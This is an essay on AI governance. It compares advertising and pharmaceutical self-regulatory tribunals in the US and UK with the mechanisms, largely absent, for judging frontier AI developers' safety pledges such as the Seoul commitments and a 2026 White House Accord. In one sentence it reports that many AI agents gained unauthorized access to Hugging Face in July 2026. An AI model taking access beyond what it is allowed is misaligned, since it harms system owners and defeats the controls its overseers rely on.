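# Industry Self-Regulatory Tribunals as Models for Judging AI Safety Pledges

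## What an industry tribunal does, and which AI safety pledges lack one

An industry tribunal is a body that an industry sets up or funds to rule on whether a company broke the industry's own written rules. Advertisers, drug companies, newspapers, stockbrokers and sports organisations have all built bodies of roughly this kind, with powers that range from little more than publishing a ruling to ending a career. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, have made many public promises about safety since 2023 but have built nothing comparable. As of early December 2026, when one of them is accused of breaking its own safety pledge, the company judges for itself whether it did, and anyone else can comment. A regulator or a court may step in if the conduct also broke a law, but whether the company kept its pledge is a separate question.

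### The parts of a tribunal

Industry tribunals vary widely, but a working one needs six things, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a developer has promised to let outside experts test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and a former employee says it released one without outside testing.

- The code is the set of written rules, here the promise itself. It has to be precise enough that somebody could break it. "Outside experts will test the model" leaves open which experts, for how long, and whether the company must wait for their results.
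- The complainant is whoever brings the accusation. Lawyers call the right to bring one standing. A tribunal that heard only rival companies would turn the former employee away.
- The fact-finder works out what happened: who had access to the model, and when. Most of the evidence sits on the company's own servers, so the fact-finder needs some way of getting at it.
- The adjudicator decides whether those facts amount to a breach of the code.
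- The sanction is what the tribunal can do to a company in breach, from publishing the ruling to expelling the company.
- The legal backstop is the public authority that can act when a company ignores the tribunal. Some tribunals have none.

Political theory offers a shorter test that partly overlaps with this one. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI using three conditions for accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. These roughly correspond to the fact-finder, the adjudicator and the sanction. Rost considers the complainant's role under a different heading, by asking whether the people a decision affects have any practical means of challenging it.

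Two of Rost's cases show why the middle condition matters. The US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises medical devices that use AI, meets all three: it reviews devices before sale and keeps a database of harms, its advisory committees let makers argue their case, and it can recall a product. Software that predicts reoffending for American sentencing courts does worse. Its statistics would be easy to check if the vendor disclosed them, but when the software errs, neither the vendor nor the courts have to answer to any structured forum, and disclosure would not create one. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are a single analyst's judgments, but the gap between publishing information and having a body that must respond to it doesn't depend on them, and it recurs in every AI pledge below.

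Standards bodies, auditors and arbitrators do not do a tribunal's job, though people often treat them as if they did. A standards body writes general rules in advance and need not decide whether any particular company broke one. An auditor examines a particular company, but usually one that hired it, and within an agreed scope. Complainants don't start audits, and an audit produces a report that doesn't require anyone to impose anything as a result. An arbitrator makes binding decisions, but typically in a contract dispute between two parties who agreed to arbitrate. The former employee in the example could perhaps arbitrate over unpaid wages, but she has no contract that entitles her to have the model tested.

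One organisation can do several of these jobs. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision, writes rules and punishes people for breaking them. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' joint association, does not rule on complaints against its members, and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI is still only a plan.

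### The Seoul commitments and the developers' own frameworks

The broadest pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed up, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, and officials had added more names by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an online library of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It contains eight numbered undertakings, most of which depend on a safety framework that each signatory had to write for itself.

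A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under the Seoul text, the developer has to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, describe the safeguards that will keep risk below them, and state what it will do if a model crosses one. In the extreme case, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring the risk down. They were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

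A company can therefore fail in two ways. It can publish no framework, or one without thresholds, which any reader can check in an afternoon. It can also publish a good framework and not follow it, which outsiders can rarely establish because the company holds the test results and makes its decisions internally. The drafters saw some of this and included a closing note saying that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

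The commitments leave assessment mostly to the companies. A signatory may continue developing a model if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and it relies on internal accountability arrangements to keep its commitments. It may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or reveal too much of commercial value, though it should share more with its home government "as appropriate". In the last commitment, each company undertakes to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics or the public help check that it is following its framework, so a company could meet this commitment by saying that they do not help at all.

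Before hearing any cases, a tribunal would also need a rule on which version of a developer's framework counts. The signatories may change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they give public reasons. This seems sensible in a field where last year's tests go out of date, but it would make adjudication awkward. If a developer loosened a safeguard in its framework a week before releasing a model that would have failed the old version, it would be unclear whether the developer had broken its pledge or merely updated it.

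An episode just before the Seoul summit suggests how an accusation of a broken pledge can go unresolved without a tribunal. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) recounts that in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough in light of this, the ministry replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The three companies may have had good reasons for the delay, or may have understood the promise differently. An adjudicator would have asked what exactly they had promised and by when, and would have had to publish an answer or explain why it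 couldn't.

### The White House Accord

The most recent pledge has fewer signatories and is more specific about its mechanisms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes). Several other company heads, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both agreed to the Seoul commitments, so a tribunal that judged only the Accord could not judge two companies that have already made safety pledges elsewhere.

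The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the one-page document, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits". Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that ensure the models do not hack into other systems. It is to empower an internal team to check that the controls work and fix what doesn't. An independent external auditor or evaluator is also to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and said it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves.

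The Accord has some substance as a code but little detail, as its clause on hacking shows. In July 2026, a large number of AI agents gained unauthorized access to the open-source platform Hugging Face. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the incident as one source of the pressure on the industry. If a signatory's agents did the same, the clause could plausibly be read in two ways. The company may have promised controls that *ensure* its models do not hack, in which case the intrusion is itself a breach. Or it may have promised robust controls, which can fail once without a breach. The Accord gives nobody the authority to choose between these readings.

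MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reported that the accord also sets no consequences for a breach, and the law firm Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism. When asked whether the accord was binding in any way, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding". It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so six companies could pass six different audits. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained to the BBC that the companies get to define what counts as safety.

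The signatories have since set dates for some of their commitments. On 3 December 2026 they met members of the Super Intelligence Force, the group of senior officials that Trump set up in October to coordinate federal AI policy. According to the White House's account, reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is softer, since each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the Accord. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, and they stressed the need for standards for auditing the controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

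Somewhat oddly, the auditors are due up to a month before the minimum standards, and nobody has set a date for the auditing standards. An auditor hired in December may at first have to check a company's controls against only the company's own description of them.

Even with every control in place on time, it is hard to see where a complaint would go. If an engineer believed that her company had switched off monitoring during a training run to save money, the external auditor, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", may well discover the lapse if the run falls within the audit's scope. The auditor would then report to the board committee, which would have to see that the company fixed the problem. Perhaps that would happen quickly, which may matter more for safety than any verdict. But the Accord's controls give the engineer no right to a hearing and the public no right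 to see the report, and nobody has to state whether the company broke its pledge. The committee's review of compliance comes nearest to a ruling, but the reviewers are directors of the company under review, and "independent" here normally means that they are not its managers.

The government has not filled this gap so far. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Super Intelligence Force as having four months to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, and does not list judging individual companies among its tasks. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. It could in principle act as a legal backstop, but it enforces its own statutes rather than the Accord, and a backstop ordinarily acts after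 another body has reviewed the case.

### Three positions on industry tribunals

Whether a tribunal would improve on this depends on what one thinks such bodies can do, and opinion divides roughly three ways.

Optimists argue that voluntary tribunals can work because companies have reasons to submit to them without being forced, at least at the start: a ruling from people who know the trade is quicker than a lawsuit, customers trust an industry that polices itself, and the likely alternative is legislation. The main evidence for this is advertising review in the United States and Britain, and British drug promotion is a harder test. The Accord's signatories have similarly defended voluntary commitments but have not proposed a tribunal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the Accord as "a start" and as one "that the whole industry could come to", according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits'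 To 'Real Risks'* (2026).

Others think that tribunals work only with law behind them. A company that can leave whenever it dislikes a ruling will obey the minor rulings and leave over a major one, which in AI might mean holding back a model that was very expensive to train. FINRA is the usual model, since American brokers cannot simply leave it. People who take this view may accept the industry writing the rules and even judging cases, but they want a public authority to make membership compulsory and enforce the penalties. The Accord's line about codifying its steps in law leaves room for this, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring.

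The third position is that an industry should not judge itself at all. Whoever pays for a tribunal tends to help choose its members and draft its code, and can make both sympathetic to the industry without ever interfering in a case. Legal force would not fix this and might only give a sympathetic tribunal more authority. The usual example is the long argument over the British press. Sport partly addressed the problem by moving its judges outside the sports bodies. In the AI debate, Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", as Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reported. Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, gave a milder warning that it could mean "only minimal safeguards".

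The last two camps are both sceptical of the Accord, so their disagreement is easy to miss. One worries about a tribunal's power and the other about its loyalty. Fixing one problem may not fix the other, because a tribunal with every legal power it needs may still go easy on the companies that fund it, and companies may be free to ignore an independent one.

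## The case for voluntary tribunals: advertising review in the United States and Britain

The best evidence for voluntary tribunals comes from advertising. British advertisers set up their system in 1961, and the American industry founded the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971. Neither body can impose fines, yet large companies routinely respond to the complaints it hears.

Supporters argue that a misleading ad hurts honest competitors as well as customers. James Best, who chairs the committee that writes the British advertising code, argued in ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* that responsible advertisers gain from fair competition and from audiences who trust them. If so, companies have a commercial reason to fund a tribunal and monitor one another. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation, a foundation attached to NAD's parent organisation, uses the Super Bowl as its example.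 Estimates for a 30-second slot in 2026 ran from $8 million to $10 million, and an advertiser who thinks a rival's ad is misleading usually goes to NAD before going to court.

NAD is quicker than a court and usually much cheaper. Its staff review only advertising claims, and they publish their reasons so that other companies can learn from a ruling. Companies also lose little by complying, because an NAD decision is not a finding that they broke the law, and an advertiser who changes an ad admits nothing.

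Mark Meador, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that "Industry self-regulation is better for everyone than government regulation", as quoted in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). In Britain, the Advertising Association, a trade body, points out in *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry* that the government expects the competition regulator to return at least ten times what it costs taxpayers, and suggests that the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) does considerably better. The association infers this from the ASA's wide scope and low cost, and nobody seems to have measured it.

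Most of these people run, fund or cooperate with the bodies they praise, so the bodies' procedures and caseloads are better evidence. This evidence supports a good part of the argument.

### How a case runs at the National Advertising Division

BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs NAD, describes the review process in *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025). A complaint may run to 20 pages, plus exhibits, and must identify every claim the challenger wants reviewed, including implied claims. Almost anyone may file, but a company challenging a competitor on the standard track pays between $10,000 and $48,000, depending on its revenue, with a discount for the organisation's partners. NAD also monitors the market and opens cases itself.

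NAD will not hear a case that is already before a court, so a company that prefers a judge can avoid its review by taking the dispute to court. NAD can also refuse claims too technical for its staff to analyse meaningfully.

If NAD accepts the complaint, the advertiser has 15 business days to respond with its substantiation, the evidence behind the claim. The advertiser has to show that it had support when it made the claim, as Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *National Advertising Division Updates* (2025) points out, so a study commissioned after the complaint arrives will generally be too late. The challenger doesn't have to prove the claim false. This matters because NAD cannot force anyone to hand over documents, and an advertiser that withholds its evidence has nothing to defend the claim with. The advertiser can show trade secrets to NAD alone if the challenger gets a thorough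 summary.

The challenger then has ten business days to reply, and the advertiser has ten more for a final response. NAD may meet each side over the next 15 business days, and it has 20 after the last meeting to write its decision. If everyone uses all the time available and NAD asks for nothing further, the process takes 70 business days, or about 14 weeks. A fast track for disputes about a single well-defined issue limits submissions to five pages and normally produces a decision within 20 business days. A complex track, with longer submissions and fees of up to $79,000, handles cases that involve several expert reports or difficult scientific evidence.

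When NAD rules against a claim in a standard or complex track case, the advertiser has five business days to say whether it will comply or appeal. NAD publishes the decision with each side's position, its own reasoning and a short statement from the advertiser. The proceedings are confidential until publication, and NAD may drop a case if one of the parties publicises it. After publication, neither side may use the ruling in its advertising. These rules probably make companies more willing to take part, but they also mean the public learns of a dispute only once it is over.

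Appeals go to the National Advertising Review Board (NARB). An advertiser has a right to appeal, but a challenger must first persuade the board's chair that a panel would be substantially likely to reach a different result. A standard panel has five members: three from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one from the public. No one whose employer sells a competing product can serve on the panel. The panel considers only the evidence that NAD had, but it owes NAD's findings no deference.

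Three votes decide an appeal, so the three advertisers could always outvote the other two members. This worries me less because advertisers are not always the defendants.

The same companies both bring challenges and face them. In 2025 NAD published decisions in four challenges that the oral-care company GuruNanda brought against Procter & Gamble, while a NARB panel ruled on a challenge that Procter & Gamble brought against GuruNanda. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile frequently challenge each other. A panellist who votes for a lax standard one year might regret it the next, when a competitor relies on it.

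If an advertiser refuses to take part or ignores the outcome, NAD refers the case to a government agency, normally the FTC, and announces the referral. For example, Procter & Gamble challenged advertising for the diaper brand Rascals, partly over claims of superiority, and in April 2025 NAD published a decision recommending that Rascals modify or discontinue claims. A compliance case followed, and by November NAD had referred it to the government. The agency then decides what to do. BBB National Programs tells companies only that the FTC will review a referral "for possible enforcement action".

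NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, according to its annual report. Competitors brought 106 of them, 34 came from NAD's own monitoring, three came from public-interest groups, and none came from individual consumers. NAD ruled on the substance of the advertising in 92 cases and fully cleared the advertiser in only six. Few companies would pay tens of thousands of dollars to bring a weak case, and NAD chooses its own monitoring cases, so the low number of clearances doesn't show that NAD is harsh. Twelve cases ended in a referral to the government, including one about T-Mobile, so referrals aren't limited to obscure online sellers.

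NARB panels heard eight appeals. The annual report's case list records six decisions as upheld, one as upheld in part and one as overturned, although its summary table counts all eight as upheld.

### How the Advertising Standards Authority works

The British system separates writing the rules from judging cases. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), whose members are trade associations for advertisers, agencies and media owners, writes the code for non-broadcast advertising, and a sister committee writes the one for television and radio. The ASA applies both codes, which require ads to be legal, decent, honest and truthful. It therefore considers offence and harm as well as accuracy, whereas NAD mostly considers accuracy.

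The ASA Council decides whether an ad broke the rules, and most of its members come from outside the advertising industry. CAP's staff enforce the rulings, but its member associations don't see the individual cases the staff handle, according to CAP's *Compliance Procedures*. CAP also checks ads before publication, for free and in confidence, and answered 4,343 requests for these checks in 2025. The advice doesn't bind the ASA, which can still rule against an advertiser who followed it.

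Advertisers and complainants can challenge a Council ruling through the Independent Reviewer, who can ask the Council to reconsider if there is evidence that the decision or the process was flawed. Sir Hayden Phillips held the post for 15 years, and Sarah Munby has now taken over after an interim reviewer. A company can also ask the High Court for judicial review, in which the judge considers whether the ASA acted lawfully and fairly but does not decide again whether the ad was misleading.

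The ASA's funding is well designed to protect its independence. Advertisers pay a levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space, which media agencies add to their invoices and pass to two collecting bodies, Asbof and Basbof. As the ASA's *Our funding* explains, the levy is voluntary and the ASA does not know who pays it. The ASA therefore can't favour its funders, and advertisers can't credibly threaten to stop paying if a ruling goes against them.

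This arrangement, which dates from the mid-1970s, is under strain because it relies on spending that passes through agencies and so misses much of online advertising. Decision Marketing's *Tech giants cough up as ASA seeks funding overhaul* reported that Google and Meta had contributed money while an industry taskforce worked on a replacement. The two companies' contributions lack the anonymity that makes the levy attractive, and the ASA rules on ads that appear on their platforms.

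In 2025 the ASA resolved 40,119 complaints about 25,397 cases, according to the ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context*. It closed 22,220 of those cases without an investigation and resolved most of the rest informally, typically after the advertiser agreed to make changes. It formally investigated 383 cases, of which it upheld 279 wholly or partly and rejected 30. The other 74 were withdrawn. For non-broadcast ads, 89% of formal investigations met their target of 60 or 115 days, depending on the type of case.

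A July 2025 ruling shows that a case can start without a complaint from a rival. British rules prohibit advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. The ASA used software to scan online ads for weight-loss drugs and opened a set of investigations based on what it found. One concerned an ad by the online pharmacy HealthExpress that showed part of an injection pen, referred to a "once-a-week" treatment and offered 10% off.

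The ASA ruled that hints like these amounted to promoting a prescription-only medicine and banned the ad. The rulings in this group also established that, because every injectable weight-loss treatment is a prescription-only medicine, phrases such as "weight-loss injections" or pictures of the device can break the rule even if the ad names no product. Other pharmacies could work out from this what to take down. The ASA could see all the facts in the ad and did not have to assess whether the drug worked.

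The ASA sometimes sides with the advertiser. In another 2025 case, it rejected complaints about a Barclays ad because the ad was clearly selling advisory services to businesses and made no claim about the bank's wider carbon footprint.

### What the ASA can do to a company that refuses

The ASA and CAP have the following sanctions, roughly in order of severity:

1. Publish a ruling that names the company and tells it to change or withdraw the ad. The law firm DWF calls bad publicity the ASA's primary sanction in DWF's *ASA rulings round up* (2024).
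2. Add the company to a public list of online advertisers who keep making a claim after repeated requests to stop.
3. Have search engines remove the company's paid ads, and work with social media companies to take content down.
4. Issue an Ad Alert, which advises media owners to refuse the company advertising space.
5. Ask trade bodies to withdraw commercial privileges. The Royal Mail, for example, can cancel its discount on bulk mail, which can make a direct-mail campaign prohibitively expensive.
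6. Require the company to have its posters checked before they go up, for as long as two years. This applies to persistent or serious breaches on taste, decency or social responsibility.
7. Refer the company to a public authority. Trading Standards, the consumer-protection service, handles misleading non-broadcast ads, while Ofcom, the communications regulator, stands behind the rules for television and radio.

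Trading Standards decides whether to act on a referral, but its powers go well beyond the ASA's. When the ASA referred the ticket reseller Viagogo, the law firm RPC noted in *ASA refers Viagogo to Trading Standards for misleading advertising* that the penalties then available included fines and up to two years in prison.

Most of the sanctions on the list work because advertisers need someone else to run their ads. A company that ignores the ASA's opinion still can't make a newspaper print its ad. The newspaper's trade association belongs to the committee that wrote the code, and refusing one advertiser costs the paper fairly little. ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025) gives a 97% enforcement rate for formal investigations in the first half of the year, though that is the system's own count.

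Few industries have a gatekeeper like this, and even in advertising its reach is shrinking. About a third of the ASA's cases in 2025 concerned companies' own websites, apps and social media pages. No media owner can refuse space on a company's own website, so the ASA has to rely on search engines, publicity and referral. A frontier developer that offers a model through its own site is in a similar position to these advertisers. Cloud providers might act as gatekeepers for some AI models, but two of them, Google and Microsoft, have themselves signed the Seoul commitments.

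### What the model depends on

In the United States, advertising review depends first on rivals with a motive to complain. Competitors brought about three-quarters of NAD's cases in 2025, and they paid to file them because they expected to win back customers. Britain's system doesn't depend on rivals, since the public makes the overwhelming majority of complaints, and the ASA now spends more of its regulatory resources on proactive work (45%) than on complaints (38%). This works because anybody can see an ad, and software can scan millions of them. But hardly anyone outside an AI company, including rival developers, could see that it had skipped a safety test.

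The claim also has to be checkable. A company either has evidence that its product "whitens teeth in a week" or doesn't, and a panel of advertisers and one member of the public can follow the argument. NAD can handle harder science, but it closed only six complex-track cases in 2025, and its right to refuse the most technical disputes suggests its designers saw a limit to what it could judge.

Finally, NAD has a regulator behind it. *Inside NAD 2025* (2025), by the advertising law firm Davis+Gilbert, concluded that the FTC "is and will continue to be an important backstop" for NAD. The FTC rarely needs to be involved, since NAD referred only twelve cases in 2025, but every advertiser who considers walking away knows that deceptive advertising is already illegal. This makes advertising a slightly awkward example for optimists about voluntary tribunals. Advertisers can choose whether to participate,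 but the law forbids them to mislead customers either way, so the tribunal offers a quicker and more discreet way of settling questions that a public authority could take up anyway. A safety pledge has no such legal duty behind it unless breaking the pledge also breaks a law.

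## A harder test of the voluntary model: drug promotion in Britain

British drug companies run a tribunal whose cases look much more like those an AI tribunal would hear. The evidence is often technical, patients can come to harm, and the defendants are a modest number of companies that can afford good lawyers. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the trade association behind the industry's code of practice, represents more than 150 companies (Ozieranski, Mulinari and colleagues, 2025, *Self-regulation of UK's pharmaceutical industry*). The public is also unlikely to see much of the conduct that the code covers, such as sponsored training for doctors and pharmacists.

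As in advertising, the law applies alongside the industry's code. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's medicines regulator, can act against unlawful promotion whether or not a company has accepted the code.

### The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority

The ABPI sets the code, and the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) rules on complaints under it. Both organisations call the PMCPA independent, although the PMCPA acknowledges in its own documents that it is a division of the ABPI. Because the two are not legally separate, the claim of independence has to rest on who decides the cases.

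The PMCPA's case preparation manager first decides whether a complaint should go forward, then stays off the Code of Practice Panel, which rules on the case. The Panel consists of other PMCPA staff, including lawyers, pharmacists and former drug company compliance staff. Two members are enough for a ruling.

The complainant has to prove the breach on the balance of probabilities, the reverse of the rule at the National Advertising Division. A drug company might therefore benefit from keeping quiet, although the PMCPA's *Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority* requires both sides to take all reasonable steps to help. The PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025* records 192 complaints against drug companies that year. The PMCPA dropped 73 of them before asking the company to respond, most often because there was too little evidence or the code did not cover the matter. Complainants can ask an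 independent referee to review such a decision.

Either side can appeal to the Code of Practice Appeal Board. Its chair is an independent lawyer, currently Jo Martin KC, who took over in December 2025. She sits with up to eight other independent members, including doctors, pharmacists and a patients' representative, and up to eight senior drug company executives. Independent members must be in the majority for every case.

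Companies challenged 35 rulings on complaints received in 2024 and won on 18, just over half. The PMCPA emphasises that 98% of the Panel's rulings either went unchallenged or survived an appeal, but that figure is high mainly because the parties accepted 96% of the rulings.

The ABPI appoints the Appeal Board's members, after consulting the MHRA about the independent ones. Of the four industry members that the PMCPA lists for 2025, three worked for AbbVie, GSK and Jazz, which had all breached the code according to PMCPA rulings on complaints received in 2024. Like the advertisers on appeal panels in the United States, these executives help set standards that their employers must meet.

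ABPI members fund the PMCPA through an annual levy of up to £48,000 each, but in 2025 it earned more from administrative charges (£1.64 million) than from the levy (£1.23 million). Companies pay these charges when they lose a case, as either defendant or complainant. In 2025 a member paid £5,000 for each matter, roughly each separate allegation, if it accepted the Panel's ruling, and £13,000 if it appealed and lost. Members of the public pay nothing to complain.

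The PMCPA says the charges are "not fines", and a member that lost on five matters without appealing would have owed only £25,000. The charges give the PMCPA a small financial interest in finding breaches, whereas the usual worry is that industry funding makes a regulator lenient. The PMCPA shows little sign of acting on this interest. The share of cases ending in a breach ruling fell from 74% for complaints received in 2022 to 58% for those received in 2024.

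### From an undertaking to expulsion

Every company in breach must undertake to stop the activity and take all possible steps to avoid a similar breach. Breaking the undertaking is itself a breach. The code reserves Clause 2 for conduct that brings discredit on the industry. When a company breaches that clause, the PMCPA advertises the case in the medical press and charges the company £4,000 towards the cost.

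The Appeal Board can add heavier sanctions. It can make the company issue a corrective statement or recover material it has given out, order the PMCPA to audit the company's compliance procedures, and publish a reprimand. As a last resort, it can report the company to the ABPI's board, which may suspend or expel it from the association. Suspension requires a majority of at least 75%.

The Appeal Board seldom goes this far. Of the 119 cases that went ahead after complaints received in 2024, 69 ended in a ruling of at least one breach and 16 in a ruling of a Clause 2 breach, but the Appeal Board imposed sanctions of its own in only two. As of May 2026, it had not required a corrective statement or reported anyone to the ABPI's board over any complaint received since the start of 2022.

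### Companies outside the ABPI and the role of the regulator

A company can accept the PMCPA's jurisdiction without joining the ABPI. Such a company pays no levy, but its charges are slightly higher. If a company refuses jurisdiction, the PMCPA passes the complaint to the MHRA.

The two bodies' remits overlap. The MHRA also investigates complaints about medicines advertising, and its *Advertising Investigations* (2026) names the PMCPA as an alternative for advertisements aimed at health professionals. Pharmacies, clinics and online influencers are not drug companies, so complaints about them fall outside the code, and the PMCPA typically refers these to the MHRA or the Advertising Standards Authority.

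A company that leaves the code is still subject to the regulator, but it escapes the rules that are stricter than the law. In a consultation on its procedures, the PMCPA (2026) acknowledged that a company can currently leave while a complaint is pending, which may delay any action against it. In some cases the PMCPA could not recover the cost of work it had already done. It now proposes that companies remain liable for every complaint received before they gave notice.

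The MHRA makes leaving much less attractive than it would be for a frontier developer, which has no equivalent regulator.

### The Novo Nordisk case

In June 2021 a complainant who claimed to be a concerned health professional sent the PMCPA a LinkedIn post about a free webinar on setting up a weight-management service. A training company was offering the webinar, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Saxenda, was paying for it. Novo Nordisk was also paying for participants to receive a patient group direction, a written instruction that lets professionals such as pharmacists supply a medicine without a separate prescription for each patient. The direction covered only Saxenda and normally cost £79.

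According to the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3525/6/21*, Novo Nordisk had agreed to fund training for up to 13,000 health professionals over two years, at a cost of up to £350,500. By July 2021, 4,399 people had completed the course and 599 had activated a direction.

Novo Nordisk denied every allegation. It argued that its support was at arm's length because the training company had designed the course and then approached it for sponsorship. It also said its external lawyers had confirmed that this was compliant. It suspected malice, possibly involving a rival company, and asked what the PMCPA had done to check the complainant's identity.

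Much of the evidence against Novo Nordisk came from documents it supplied. Under its contract with the training company, its representatives would attend the training and receive participants' details so that they could follow up. One module of the webinar had 21 slides on Saxenda and its drug class, while other drugs appeared on only two slides in the whole presentation. Another slide was titled "Pricing and Potential Profit".

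The Panel ruled that the course was disguised promotion and that the free directions were an inducement to prescribe. Novo Nordisk accepted two breaches, both for failing to declare its sponsorship clearly, and appealed the rest. It lost every appeal in September 2022. At the appeal it conceded that it could not have approved the webinar under the code if it had produced the material itself. The Appeal Board published a reprimand and reported the company to the ABPI's board.

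The ABPI's board considered the case that October. Most of the members present wanted to suspend Novo Nordisk immediately, but they fell short of the required 75%, so the board ordered an audit to check whether this was a one-off. The audit did not reassure them, and in March 2023, almost 21 months after the complaint, those voting agreed unanimously to suspend the company for two years. Pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension* reports that this was the first suspension since Astellas's in 2016.

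The directors did not protect Novo Nordisk, even though the ABPI's former president was a senior manager there, as Research Professional News' *Novo Nordisk blocked from pharmaceutical industry group membership for two years* reported.

The suspension came with further audits in late 2023 and late 2024, regular progress reports and checks on the company's materials before use. In April 2024 the board still doubted that Novo Nordisk had taken the case seriously enough at a global level. In March 2025, after the final audit, it voted unanimously to restore full membership without conditions. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group* noted that the audit details are confidential, so outsiders cannot verify the improvement. In rulings on complaints received in 2024, while the company was still suspended, the PMCPA found 12 companies in breach of Clause 2, including Novo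 Nordisk.

### What suspension costs a company

According to the ABPI, suspension removed Novo Nordisk from the association's board and other groups and ended its access to the association's information and briefings. These losses matter to a company that wants a say in medicines policy, because the ABPI is one of Britain's most powerful lobby groups. Novo Nordisk also faced the bad publicity and the audits.

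But it could go on selling its medicines, because a trade association has no say over licences. The suspension carried no fine either.

Novo Nordisk remained subject to the code and to the PMCPA throughout. This was sensible, because an association that simply expelled offenders would lose its influence over them. Novo Nordisk could have left and dealt only with the MHRA, but it chose to spend two years satisfying its competitors. That is a fair point in favour of voluntary tribunals, but it is weaker evidence of what a company would do if a ruling meant losing a major product.

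### The critics and the PMCPA's reforms

The system's main academic critics see the case as part of a pattern. In *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015) studied the British and Swedish systems from 2004 to 2012. They suggested more checks on material before publication, active monitoring, larger fines and more publicity for rulings.

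*Patterns of company misconduct, recidivism, and complaint resolution delays*, a later study by Shai Mulinari, Pashley and Ozieranski, examined 18 years of British cases. The PMCPA took an average of 11.8 weeks to conclude a case in 2004 and 38.4 weeks in 2021. Improper promotion can remain profitable during the delay. Many of the companies were repeat offenders. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Delayed rulings on drug company marketing code breaches 'untenable' for patient health* quotes Mulinari, a sociologist at Lund University, as arguing that "there are no true financial penalties for breaching companies".

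The critics also object to the ABPI's position, because it lobbies for drug companies while overseeing the standards for their conduct, and its own board decided when to suspend Novo Nordisk and when to readmit it. Piotr Ozieranski of the University of Bath and colleagues said the readmission reflected "systemic failures". He and Mulinari had already called for stronger regulation, as reported in Medical Xpress' *Self-regulation of pharma industry marketing is unsustainable and failing patients* (2023).

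The ABPI defends the system as "proportionate, transparent, and effective" and treats the high number of complaints as evidence that regulation works. The PMCPA received 149 complaints in 2023, compared with 103 for its counterpart in Switzerland, 59 in Sweden and 22 in Germany. The higher number could equally reflect worse conduct, but even the critics behind the 18-year study considered Britain better than most European countries at identifying potential breaches, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Persistent and severe misconduct' triggers call for reform*.

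Alex Fell, the PMCPA's chief executive, called delay the organisation's highest priority and blamed it on a rise in the number and complexity of complaints. The average time taken rose to 60 weeks for complaints received in 2023, then fell to 52 weeks for those received in 2024. After hiring more Panel members, the PMCPA issued 161 rulings in 2025, up from 104, and cut its open cases from 155 to 81. A year is still far longer than a standard advertising case takes in the United States.

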